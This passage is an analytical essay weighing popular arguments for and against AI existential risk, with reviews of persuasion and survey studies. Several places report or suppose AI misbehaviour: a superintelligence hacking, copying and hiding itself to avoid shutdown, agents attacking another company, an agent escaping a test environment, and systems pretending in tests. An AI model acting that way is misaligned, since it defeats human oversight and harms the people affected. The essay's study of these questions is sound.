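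Aikin and Casey also warn against the iron man, an argument that a commentator has made stronger than its author did. Suppose a sceptic says that chatbots only predict the next word and so can't be dangerous. A friendly commentator says the sceptic really means that training on text gives a system no lasting goals. That is a better argument and may deserve an answer. But the commentator is being unfair if he then accuses the people who answered the original remark of attacking a straw man. When improving an argument, it is safer to say that the improvements are your own.

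### Three popular sceptical arguments

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, collected arguments that sceptics make in newspapers, blogs and interviews, and rewrote three of them as premises and conclusions. They chose the three for their popularity and did not claim that any particular critic would accept these versions. Grace's better objections, such as the one about corporations, are not among them. The paper therefore tests the scepticism the public mostly hears.

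According to the distraction argument, talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does. In the reconstructed version, such talk increases hype and investment, helps technology executives dominate policy discussions while they advocate self-regulation, lets companies frame public debate around the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that doesn't exist yet. If it has these effects, it distracts from present harms.

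Swoboda and colleagues examine the argument that talk of extinction from AI is a distraction. For each effect the argument relies on, they ask whether it exists, whether extinction talk causes it and whether it would distract anyone. Funding for generative AI had grown nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the funding and the worry about extinction. Tobacco and energy executives also dominated policy discussions, usually by playing risks down. In 2024, California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is "largely unsupported", though they allow that some distraction may occur.

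The paper seems right about the four effects, but it holds the critics to a stricter standard than its own argument. It faults them for not showing that extinction talk causes anything, then points out that interest in AI ethics grew or held steady while extinction talk increased. That trend doesn't show causation either, since interest might otherwise have grown faster.

Even if concern about catastrophic risk does distract people from present harms, that doesn't change the probability of catastrophe. Calling the risk a distraction also assumes that it matters less than the present harms, which someone who puts that probability at 10% will deny.

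According to the argument from human frailty, AI can threaten humanity's existence only if people are careless, ignorant or malicious. Reducing those failings would therefore reduce the risk, and we have good reasons to reduce them anyway. The conclusion is that there is little need to spend much on scenarios in which a superintelligence takes over. Swoboda and colleagues reject this conclusion because a society can work on both human failings and takeover scenarios, and it may have to study takeovers to find out which failings matter most.

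They also doubt the first premise, because several research teams might each behave sensibly and still produce results that are dangerous in combination. A defender can reply that failing to coordinate is a human failing too. But by that definition every technological accident comes from human frailty, and the premise no longer helps anyone decide what to do.

One of their replies is less convincing. They note that leading researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree so widely that at least one group of experts must be badly wrong, and suggest that this may call for more drastic precautions. The disagreement could equally be a reason to trust Hinton's warning less.

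The checkpoints argument says that people will have many chances to stop a dangerous AI. The psychologist Steven Pinker gave the shortest version when he wrote that the way to deal with a doomsday computer is not to build one. Others add that an AI would need people to supply its electricity and chips until the whole economy ran without them. Eric Schmidt, then at Google's parent company, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice the problem and switch the computers off. (He has since become more worried, mainly about misuse.)

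Swoboda and colleagues think that checkpoints after superintelligence arrives come too late, because such a system could hack, persuade people and copy itself. Earlier checkpoints require people to recognise a dangerous system in time and agree not to build it. Swoboda and colleagues are pessimistic about this because no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, called for in 2023.

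The argument as they reconstruct it concludes only that people *can* prevent the catastrophe. Most proponents agree, which is why they ask for pauses. The sceptic also needs to show that people *will* prevent it, and the events of 2026 give evidence for and against this. In July, OpenAI did not notice its agents' attack on another company until that company contacted it, which counts against Schmidt's argument. But in September, Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk all endorsed a slowdown, which is more agreement than the 2023 letter suggested was likely, though it is uncertain whether they will actually slow down.

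Swoboda and colleagues also misdescribe the position of one proponent, Carlsmith. They treat existential risk as the risk of extinction, and say that Carlsmith does not define the term himself and describes a loss of power that ends in extinction. He does define it, and in his account humanity could lose power permanently without dying out. This further weakens the checkpoints argument, because people might hand over control gradually, for sound business reasons, and pass every checkpoint without seeing anything that looked like an attack.

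### Testing the distraction claim

The distraction argument depends on a claim about people's attention, and researchers can test part of that claim. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first and third were in the United States, and the second was split evenly between the United States and Britain.

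Some participants read five headlines, with short summaries, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would see different content in the same tone. Depending on the study, everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how much impact they would have.

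The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the headlines also distracted people from AI's present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

| Study | What participants rated about present harms | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
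| 1 | AI's capability to cause them | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| 3 | AI's capability to cause them | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| 3 | AI's capability to cause them | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| 2 | Likelihood | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| 3 | Likelihood | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| 2 | Impact | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| 3 | Impact | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-value is the probability of a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted here for the number of tests. Six of the seven changes are increases, but only one is clearly more than chance. The seventh is a fall of 0.42 in the second study, with a p-value just above the usual threshold of 0.05. This is the best evidence of distraction in the project, but the third study, with 4,800 people instead of 3,000, found no similar fall.

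The experiments are decent evidence that a few stories about extinction don't stop people worrying about present harms, but much weaker evidence about governments. Someone filling in a questionnaire can rate both dangers nine out of ten, but a regulator with twelve staff can't assign all twelve to both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise chatbots, also says that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

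Critics often have governments in mind. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* cites a House of Lords committee which said that exaggerated fears about human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. To test whether such fears do distract policymakers, researchers would have to count things like committee hours, budgets and enforcement cases, and estimate what they would have been if nobody had mentioned extinction. The claim that these fears distract the public looks probably false, but the claim about policymakers remains open until someone does this well.

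### Arguments from motive

Another popular response to the warnings is to ask what the people who give them stand to gain. The philosopher Huw Price collects several examples from 2023 in *Big bang, low bar* (2024). *Nature*'s editors compared talk of extinction to a magician's sleight of hand and wrote that the image of an all-powerful AI helps technology firms attract investment and avoid regulation. *The Washington Post* quoted critics who thought the claims sounded "closer to a religion than research".

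The suspicion returned in September 2026. The Canadian technology critic Paris Marx asked in Zeteo whether people should trust the industry's account of where its technology is heading, and compared that account to the plot of a science fiction blockbuster. Prospect's essayist argued that boosters and doomers are more alike than they seem, because both proclaim the technology's awesome power.

The newsletter Big Technology replied that the warnings would be terrible marketing, because they had prompted calls for hearings and pauses just as OpenAI and Anthropic needed rapid growth to justify their valuations and prepare to go public. It added that whistleblowers can benefit from speaking up, through podcasts, book deals and jobs with campaign groups, but that this doesn't invalidate what they say.

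Motives matter when we are relying on somebody's word. Suppose, with invented numbers, that we think it equally likely that a laboratory employee does or doesn't believe AI could kill everyone. Employees who believe it warn the public 20% of the time, and employees who don't believe it do so 2% of the time. If she warns the public, the probability that she means it is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.20}{0.5 \times 0.20 + 0.5 \times 0.02} \approx 0.91.$$

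If warnings bring fame and money, so that 10% of the unbelievers give them too, the probability that she is sincere falls to 67%. Her warning is then much weaker evidence of sincerity, but it still counts in favour of it. It would count against her sincerity only if unbelievers were *more* likely than believers to give warnings. Someone who gives up a well-paid job to speak is less likely to be insincere, though the book deals make insincerity a little more likely again.

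All of this concerns whether she believes what she says. To judge whether she is right, we can examine her reasons directly, if she has given them. You can check an umbrella seller's claim that it is raining by looking out of the window. Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is largely testimony, so it is reasonable to ask about his interests and his record. Carlsmith's 5% is the product of six numbers, one for each premise of his argument. Anyone can check those premises, and the calculation would be the same whoever had paid for it.

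The same goes for critics of scepticism. Risto Uuk, the second author of the paper on popular sceptical arguments, works for the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the 2023 pause letter. His affiliation is a good reason to check that the paper states the sceptics' arguments fairly, but not to reject its objections, which readers can judge for themselves. Companies also have motives to reassure people. Nick Clegg, one of the sceptics quoted in the paper, was then a senior executive at Meta.

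Critics sometimes dismiss concern about a risk as a religion. People may hold a belief because it gives their lives meaning, or because they grew up watching *The Terminator*, but that doesn't make the belief false. It can make their agreement weaker evidence, though. A hundred people in one social circle who picked up a belief from each other provide much less evidence for it than a hundred people who reached it separately. So the charge may be a fair reason to give a petition less weight, but it doesn't refute the argument behind the petition.

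### Proponents' weak moves

Price's article contains the best defence of a principle that proponents often misuse. He argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He suggests commercial aviation as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. It has about three serious accidents a year among 100,000 flights a day, or roughly one per 10 million flights. Something that could kill eight billion people should be at least that safe.

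It is sensible to take a less probable danger seriously when the stakes are high. But high stakes are not evidence that the danger meets even that lower bar. "This could kill everyone" describes the size of the harm, and people often hear it as a claim about its probability.

If high stakes alone could justify a demand, anyone could justify any demand by describing a terrible enough outcome. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after an imagined mugger who has no weapon but promises an astronomical reward, or threatens an astronomical harm, so that even a tiny chance that he is telling the truth seems to justify handing over your wallet. Price replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That is a fair reply, but it makes the argument depend on those probabilities, which Big Technology's writer calls guesswork with a percentage attached.

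The essay in Persuasion argues that AI might help to prevent pandemics, asteroid strikes and famine, so slowing it down could lead to deaths. It also claims that "save humanity" sounds more plausible than "destroy humanity", which is a poor argument because AI could prevent one catastrophe and then cause another. But anyone who multiplies small probabilities by enormous harms should do the same for enormous benefits.

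Price draws a stronger conclusion about the burden of proof. Criminal courts put the burden on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is so bad. Wrongly dismissing an extinction risk would be far worse, so he thinks the case for dismissing it has to meet an exceedingly high standard. He also thinks that anyone who objects to this asymmetry hasn't understood risk management.

He is right about some decisions. Suppose a precaution costs *c* and would certainly prevent a harm of size *H* that otherwise has probability *p*. The precaution is worth taking if

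$$pH > c, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p > \frac{c}{H}.$$

A larger harm lowers the probability needed to justify a precaution, as Price says, and a more expensive precaution raises it. Suppose a harm would cost $1,000. A $1 precaution that would prevent it is worth taking if the probability of harm is above 0.1%, while a $100 precaution needs a probability above 10%. So the burden of proof depends on what the proponent is asking for, and is light for a research grant and much heavier for a worldwide ban. Emergency doctors accept many false alarms about heart attacks, but they respond to most of them with a test rather than surgery.

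The formula also takes the probability *p* as given. The consequences of being wrong affect what we should do about a probability, but they can't raise it. A sceptic's failure to prove that AI is safe doesn't show that it is dangerous, just as an acquittal for lack of proof doesn't show that the defendant is innocent.

Proponents also rely heavily on the views of the people who build AI. Price recommends listening to experts and cites the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Engineers at the company that made its booster rockets warned that the rubber seals could fail in the cold, but managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's managers had aimed for a risk of about 1 in 100,000 per launch, while its engineers estimated it at about 1 in 100.

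Those engineers had designed the part whose failure they predicted. Price concedes that the link is weaker for AI, since nobody has yet built the system in question. Laboratory employees know things outsiders don't, such as how their models behave in tests and which safeguards their company skips, and we should listen carefully when they report them. But a forecast of human extinction also depends on biology, military planning and how governments react, and a researcher who trains language models may know no more about those than anyone else.

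Insiders also disagree with each other, so deferring to them means choosing which ones to defer to. A proponent who quotes insiders when they are frightened, but uses their shares in the company to discredit them when they are calm, isn't really deferring to anyone. Price rightly says that an unwelcome message is no reason to doubt the messenger, but it is no reason to believe them either.

The hardest flaw to spot is a claim that no observation could count against. Swoboda and colleagues come close to this when they discuss the later checkpoints. A superintelligence is by definition much better than people at almost everything, so they describe a way for it to get around each obstacle. It could earn money on financial markets, hack into weapons systems, and hide copies of itself before anyone could switch it off. Each step may be possible. But if the definition guarantees that the AI wins,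 no improvement in security could reduce the danger, and nothing we could find out would count against the argument. It would be better to specify what a system can do and then ask a security engineer whether it could get out of a particular data centre.

A similar problem arises with tests of current systems. If an AI misbehaves in a test, a proponent may take this as evidence that it is dangerous. If it behaves well, the proponent may say that it is only pretending. It might be, but if bad behaviour is evidence of danger, good behaviour must be some evidence against it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a system is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and that it misbehaves in the test 30% of the time if it is dangerous and 10% of the time if it is safe. Misbehaviour raises the probability of danger from 50% to 75%. Good behaviour lowers it to about 44%, a smaller change because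 a dangerous system would usually pass the test too. A proponent who won't lower the estimate at all is treating the test as uninformative, and so can't count misbehaviour as evidence of danger either.

Sceptics do the same when they count every possible accident as human frailty.

### The comparison with climate contrarians

Scholars have studied bad arguments about climate change far more systematically than bad arguments about AI. Cook, Ellerton and Kinkead (2018), in *Deconstructing climate misinformation to identify reasoning errors*, propose a six-step method. The analyst identifies the claim, writes it out as premises and a conclusion, decides whether the conclusion is meant to be certain or only probable, checks whether the conclusion follows, checks for words that change meaning, and checks whether the premises are true.

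One of their examples is the claim that the present change in climate must be natural because the climate has changed naturally before. They show that this doesn't follow by giving a parallel argument, that because a swan once died without human involvement, humans aren't involved now that another swan is dying. The climate argument works only with a hidden premise, that what didn't cause a change in the past can't be causing one now. Hardly anyone would accept that premise once it is written down.

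Cook and colleagues applied the method to 42 common claims and found that all of them fail. The claims came from an online course about climate denial that Cook had helped create, so they shouldn't be treated as a fair sample of what sceptics say. The method also covers only claims that purport to refute mainstream climate science with certainty. If a contrarian says only that human activity might not be the main cause of global warming, the analyst stops at the third step and records a failed refutation.

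The method also relies on climate science more than its authors suggest. In one example, they clarify "climate change" by rewriting a premise to say that the climate is now changing faster than natural processes can explain. This finding is well supported and settles the question, but a reader couldn't have reached it by logic alone.

A follow-up study uses a broader set of claims, drawn from a classification compiled without judging whether the claims were misleading. According to the summary by BaerbelW and Cook (2026) in *New Publication*, the most common errors were cherry-picking and slothful induction, which means ignoring relevant evidence when drawing a conclusion. In 91% of the claims, at least one fallacy was in a hidden premise.

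Climate scientist Rasmus Benestad and six colleagues tried to reproduce the results of 38 contrarian papers and released their computer code so that others could check the work, as he recounts in RealClimate's *Let's learn from mistakes* (2015). According to their study's abstract, which the blog Desdemona Despair reprints, the contrarian authors commonly left out data or earlier work that didn't fit, offered false choices between two explanations, used unsuitable statistics or got the physics wrong. Most of these authors had not worked in climate research for long, and Benestad suggests that newcomers often lack a field's unwritten knowledge.

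This largely explains why those 38 papers disagreed with the rest of the literature. It can't show how often contrarian papers are wrong, or whether outsiders make more mistakes than insiders. Benestad's team picked the most visible contrarian papers, not a random sample, as he says himself. They didn't test mainstream papers the same way because they expected to find fewer errors there. That expectation is reasonable, but without the comparison nobody can say how much worse the contrarian papers were. The economist Richard Tol, who had reviewed an earlier version and recommended against it, complained that 38 papers were too many to replicate and too few to reveal a pattern. His objection about patterns has some force, but it doesn't affect the flaws the team found in individual papers.

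AI sceptics differ from climate deniers in several ways, although AI proponents may be tempted to equate them. The sceptics dispute a forecast about machines that don't exist yet, whereas climate contrarians dispute measurements and well-tested physics. Experts also disagree more about AI. Cook and colleagues cite studies in which about 97% of publishing climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, while in the newest survey of AI researchers the middle half of the estimates ran from 1% to 25%. AI sceptics have no data set to cherry-pick, and Benestad would have no calculation to rerun. Most claims on both sides are also about what is probable, so the six-step method would be of little use for judging them.

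Writing out hidden premises can expose weak reasoning on both sides. "AI companies profit from these warnings, so the warnings are false" depends on the premise that any claim that profits the speaker is false. "The people building AI think it may kill us, so it probably will" depends on the premise that people who build a technology can foresee what it will do to civilisation.

### What a bad objection should do to your view

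People tend to become more confident in an argument after reading enough bad objections to it. That confidence is sometimes justified, depending on how hard the critics looked for a flaw.

Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that an argument is sound, and critics then produce nothing but bad objections. All the numbers here are invented. If the critics are able and have worked hard, this might happen 80% of the time when the argument is sound and only 20% of the time when it is flawed, because they would usually have found the flaw. The probability that the argument is sound becomes

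$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.80.$$

If the critics barely looked, they would produce only bad objections almost regardless, say 90% of the time when the argument is sound and 80% of the time when it is flawed. Then the probability is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.8} \approx 0.53.$$

A thorough search and a lazy one might produce word for word the same objections, but they affect the risk estimate differently. In the earlier invented example, the risk is 30% if the argument is sound and 2% if it isn't, and the initial estimate is 16%. That estimate rises to about 24% after a thorough search that finds no good objections, but only to about 17% after a lazy one.

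For AI, the popular objections are probably closer to the lazy case. Swoboda and colleagues found hardly any scholarly work that developed the sceptical position rigorously, which suggests that few academics had looked carefully for flaws in the risk arguments. There are also good objections, including several of Grace's, so anyone who has met only bad ones has mostly learned which objections are popular. This applies even more to people who hear about sceptics mainly from proponents, because bad objections are more fun to repeat.

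The same arithmetic applies to bad arguments *for* the risk. If a proponent argues that AI must be dangerous because you can't prove it is safe, your estimate of the risk should hardly change. It should fall noticeably only if able proponents have searched hard for a better argument and found none.

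## What makes a criticism persuasive, and to whom

Researchers can test whether an argument persuades people by asking them how likely a catastrophe is before and after giving them the argument. Any change in their answers is evidence about what persuades that audience. It is much weaker evidence that the argument is sound, because people also change their minds for bad reasons, and it is hardly evidence at all of how likely the catastrophe is.

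### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a public talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes, using counterarguments he had collected from colleagues and others. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event and published the results as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

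About 180 people came, and the analysis covers the 89 whose answers to both surveys could be matched. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. Their mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 left them unchanged.

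| Familiarity with the argument beforehand | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(One further person had heard nothing about it at all.)

Only two of the experts moved, both downward, which is too few to show that the experts saw through the talk. If the direction had been random, both would have gone down a quarter of the time. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to appreciate Kestin's counterarguments, such as the point that language models learn from human writing and may therefore understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI would have. They rightly call this suggestion tentative.

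The pattern among the other groups is better supported, but it has an ordinary explanation. People who have heard an argument many times have mostly made up their minds about it, while newcomers still have something to learn. That would be true of a sound argument, and also of an unsound one that the newcomers had never heard anyone answer.

The newcomers also became more confident in their estimates, by 0.8 on a five-point scale, the largest rise in any group. Listening to one side's speaker for an hour is a poor reason to become more certain about a question this hard, and that would also be true if the speaker had been a sceptic.

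Several features of the study make it risky to generalise from this audience. Its members had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and their median answer beforehand was already between 40% and 60%. The study had no control group, so nobody knows how the answers would have changed after a talk on another subject or one by an equally skilful sceptic. Some people may have thought the speaker hoped for a higher number. Forty people answered only the first survey, so anyone who left early because the talk annoyed them is missing from the results. The study also tested only one speaker, who was one of its co-authors, and the other co-author ran the conversation.

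The paper gives a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the overall shift. This compares the hypothesis that people tended to move up with the hypothesis that they were equally likely to move either way. The figure describes how people moved, but it could easily be misquoted as a figure about AI.

### Do sceptics just not know the argument?

Proponents sometimes suspect that sceptics haven't read the literature. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) gives this suspicion some support. Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses. About two thirds came from academics, a sixth from people in industry and a tenth from AI safety researchers.

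Survey respondents reported how well they knew eight technical terms, four from machine learning and four from AI safety, and how far they agreed with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Field based the statements on common objections in 42 earlier interviews with AI experts.

One of the safety terms was "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. Most respondents (63%) had never heard of it or knew only the name. Another 21% knew it well or fairly well, though the paper's abstract gives that figure as the share who had heard of it. People who knew the term better were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. Another term was "scalable oversight", methods for supervising systems that become more capable than their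 supervisors. Among people who knew it well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with its premises. The supporting numbers are small. The correlation between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so differences in familiarity account for about 5% of the variation in the answers. Only 23% of respondents knew "scalable oversight" at least fairly well, so the 15% of that group who trusted the off switch were about four people.

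The causation could also run the other way. People who already worry about AI seek out books and papers on the subject, and people who find the worry silly stop after a page or two. Similarly, people who know a lot about astrology probably have more faith in it than the average person, but we don't conclude that studying it more would persuade astronomers.

The composition of the sample makes this explanation more plausible. Most of the safety researchers came through the Cambridge fellowship that supported the survey, and people often take up safety work because they are already worried. On a scale from 1 to 5, the safety researchers' mean agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57, against 3.27 for academics. A few such people who know every term and worry a lot could produce much of a correlation this weak.

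People can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. Just over half of the respondents agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what "instrumental convergence" means, although most knew the term by name at best. Some sceptics gave reasons. One disputed a premise, complaining that the text Field had supplied simply extended a trend line. By the same logic, this person wrote, Moore's law (the steady shrinking of transistors) would eventually give us transistors smaller than the Planck length, which is far smaller than an atom.

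Field also ran an experiment, which is better evidence about cause and effect. Each participant read one of four texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote a vivid scenario of the near future. The fourth was a *Wired* article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. None of the texts clearly changed people's views. If ignorance were the main reason for scepticism, a good introduction ought to have raised concern at least slightly. But only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 per text, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. A few minutes of reading also can't teach someone a whole literature.

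The Harvard survey fits badly with Field's explanation, because before the talk people who had heard a lot about AI risk gave much the same estimates as people who had heard little, although unworried people who had heard little presumably didn't attend. Reading probably makes some people worry, and worrying probably leads others to read. To measure each effect, somebody could pay a random half of a group of AI researchers to spend several days reading the literature and then compare the two halves.

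On its own, "you haven't read enough" is a weak reply to a critic. If a missing piece of knowledge matters, the proponent can name it and say which of the critic's claims it changes.

### What researchers like to read

Gates and Burns (2022), in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, had 28 machine-learning researchers read or watch eight introductions to AI safety. The researchers rated how much they liked each one, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. A series of posts by Jacob Steinhardt, who works in machine learning himself, ranked first, and a talk by Joseph Carlsmith on his argument about power-seeking AI ranked last.

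The participants' complaints help explain this. They wanted to hear from AI researchers, disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on fear, and asked for empirical evidence instead of speculation. They were unlikely to enjoy a careful chain of premises about machines that don't exist yet, but that doesn't make it a worse argument than Steinhardt's. As one commenter on the study pointed out, some of the better-liked texts were also less direct about extinction, so people may have preferred the milder claim.

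Other features of the study could have affected the ranking. Everyone received the texts in the same order and could see the authors' names. A talk by Gates came second of the eight. Its mean score for how much people liked it was 5.4 out of 7, compared with 5.7 for Steinhardt's, and with so few participants that difference could easily be chance.

The bigger limitation is that Gates and Burns didn't measure whether anyone's estimate of the risk changed. People can like a text without being persuaded by it. Field's participants rated the Russell excerpt more favourably than the other warnings, but it didn't noticeably change their views.

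### Ten arguments and some music

In 2024 AI Impacts, the project that ran the large surveys of AI researchers, tested arguments from its published list, *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, on the American public. The list gives a few counterarguments to each argument. As *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes, AI Impacts showed each person one argument and asked before and after how likely advanced AI was to cause extinction or a substantial loss of human power.

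In the small first round, people also saw the counterarguments. Twenty-one lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 left them unchanged. Those who lowered their estimates often called the argument fairly compelling. AI Impacts later removed the counterarguments. In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimates and 15% lowered them, and the average estimate rose by about 1.3%.

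The first round is the closest available thing to a test of sceptical messages, and it suggests that a short objection can outweigh the argument it accompanies. But AI Impacts compared separate rounds rather than randomly assigning people to see the counterarguments or not, and it calls the whole exercise "small and scrappy". The main round's evidence is no stronger. Its percentages correspond to roughly 100 people moving up and 75 moving down. If each of them had been equally likely to move either way, a gap at least that large would occur about 7% of the time.

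AI Impacts had also included a decoy, which claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It was the third worst of the eleven texts at raising people's estimates, but the third best in their ratings of how compelling it was. Asking an audience whether an argument was compelling may therefore be a poor way to find out whether it changed their estimates.

The argument from expert opinion raised estimates the least, even though proponents constantly use it in public. A reader of the post plausibly suggested that the text may have lowered participants' estimates by giving 5% as an example of what experts believe, when the participants' average was 24%. So a proponent who quotes a survey of experts to a frightened audience may reassure it.

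Some campaigners have concluded that it's a mistake to start with extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages centred on existential risk haven't produced sustained public engagement. The Centre for Future Generations adds, in its summary of the paper, that concern rises when the subject is nearer harms such as disruption to jobs. The message-testing firm Engagious reached a similar view in *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), after playing messages about AI risk to focus groups of conservatives and liberals in July and August 2026. The story that worked with both groups began with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, went on to the attack on Hugging Face, and ended with future catastrophe.

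These findings are about how to win support for safety rules. Focus groups are small, and a story that begins with data centres and ends with catastrophe may work because listeners' worry about data centres carries over to the catastrophe. That wouldn't be a reason to believe in the catastrophe. Sceptics' messages have been tested much less in this way, so nobody can say whether the best sceptical message would do better or worse.

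### Winning a debate

In June 2023 the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against it. Before the debate, 67% of the audience agreed with the motion, and 92% said they might change their minds. Afterwards, 64% agreed. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records this as a win for LeCun and Mitchell.

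Von Wendt reports in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023) that the voting system broke down at the end of the debate. The organisers asked people to cast their second vote by email, and it is unknown how many did. The three-point change between the votes could easily reflect who replied.

A Munk Debates notice also says that "only 3 percent" of the audience changed their opinions, which doesn't follow. Suppose the same people voted both times, and that *a* per cent of them switched from agreeing to disagreeing while *b* per cent switched the other way. The votes tell us only that

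$$a - b = 3.$$

If *b* is zero, 3% of the audience changed sides. But *b* could be as high as 33, in which case *a* is 36 and 69% of the audience changed sides.

Von Wendt firmly supports the proponents and had expected them to win easily. LeCun accepted that superhuman AI is possible but thought people would keep it under control, and von Wendt suspects this made him look moderate next to Mitchell, who called the worry ungrounded speculation. He also thinks an audience takes in familiar points, such as that people have always feared new technology, more easily than an unfamiliar theory about AI. He calls this speculative. A commenter who watched the same debate thought the sceptics had made the best points, but moved slightly towards Bengio because the sceptics had said only things the commenter already knew and agreed with.

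That is a sensible way to respond to a debate. It also makes a swing in opinion a poor measure of who argued better, because a side can make excellent points that everyone in the audience has already taken into account.

Direct argument between two people seems to be even less effective. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate political and social questions in writing for ten minutes, against another person or the AI model GPT-4, with topics and sides assigned at random. On average, people who debated another human ended up more attached to the side they had been told to argue for. Arguing for a position seems to have persuaded them more than hearing the case against it.

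The exception was GPT-4 when it had a few facts about its opponent, such as age, education and political affiliation. Those opponents tended to move towards its side. GPT-4's side was also assigned at random, so it argued for a proposition in some debates and against it in others. Its success therefore didn't depend on being right.

### Changing minds with facts

The most encouraging experiments concern conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and had an AI model argue against it with evidence that addressed their reasons for believing it. Belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Many psychologists had thought that evidence could hardly change such beliefs.

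Perhaps people listened because an AI seems impartial and they lose nothing by admitting a mistake to a machine. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested this by telling some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert, though all were talking to an AI. Among 955 people, the label made no detectable difference. Only 45% of the "expert" group clearly took the AI for a human, while 21% suspected an AI and the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI didn't change the result.

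Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by 10 points on a 100-point scale, compared with only 5 points for other poorly supported beliefs, such as pseudoscience.

*Just the Facts* (2026) examines which parts of these conversations reduce belief. Belief fell more when the AI relied more on evidence and reasoned rebuttal. Building rapport, telling stories and appealing to empathy didn't show the same relationship. A single message tailored to the person's belief had an estimated 79% of the effect of a whole conversation. People who talked to the AI about something unrelated didn't change their belief.

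This should cheer up anyone who prefers evidence to rhetoric, but it may not carry over to AI risk. A person who thinks the moon landings were faked is mistaken about something that happened, and the AI has a large stock of photographs, rock samples and documents to draw on. Someone who gives extinction a 20% chance isn't contradicting any such record, and neither is someone who gives it 0.1%. The method should work best on the factual steps in their reasoning, for instance whether an AI agent has ever broken out of a test environment. (One has.)

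### The choices a critic has to make

The conspiracy experiments suggest that specific criticism is more persuasive. "This is science fiction" gives a proponent nothing to reconsider. But if a proponent thinks governments will be slow to respond to accidents, a critic can cite cases where they responded quickly. To do that, the critic has to know which belief the proponent relies on, and the easiest way to find out is to ask.

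A sweeping dismissal may still do well with a general audience, as Mitchell's perhaps did, because people can understand it without following a chain of reasoning. It may also look more successful in a survey, because a specific objection usually changes only one premise and so changes the total estimate modestly. The Harvard survey recorded estimates in ranges, one of which was 5% to 20%, so it would have shown no change if a critic had persuaded someone to halve their estimate from 18% to 9%.

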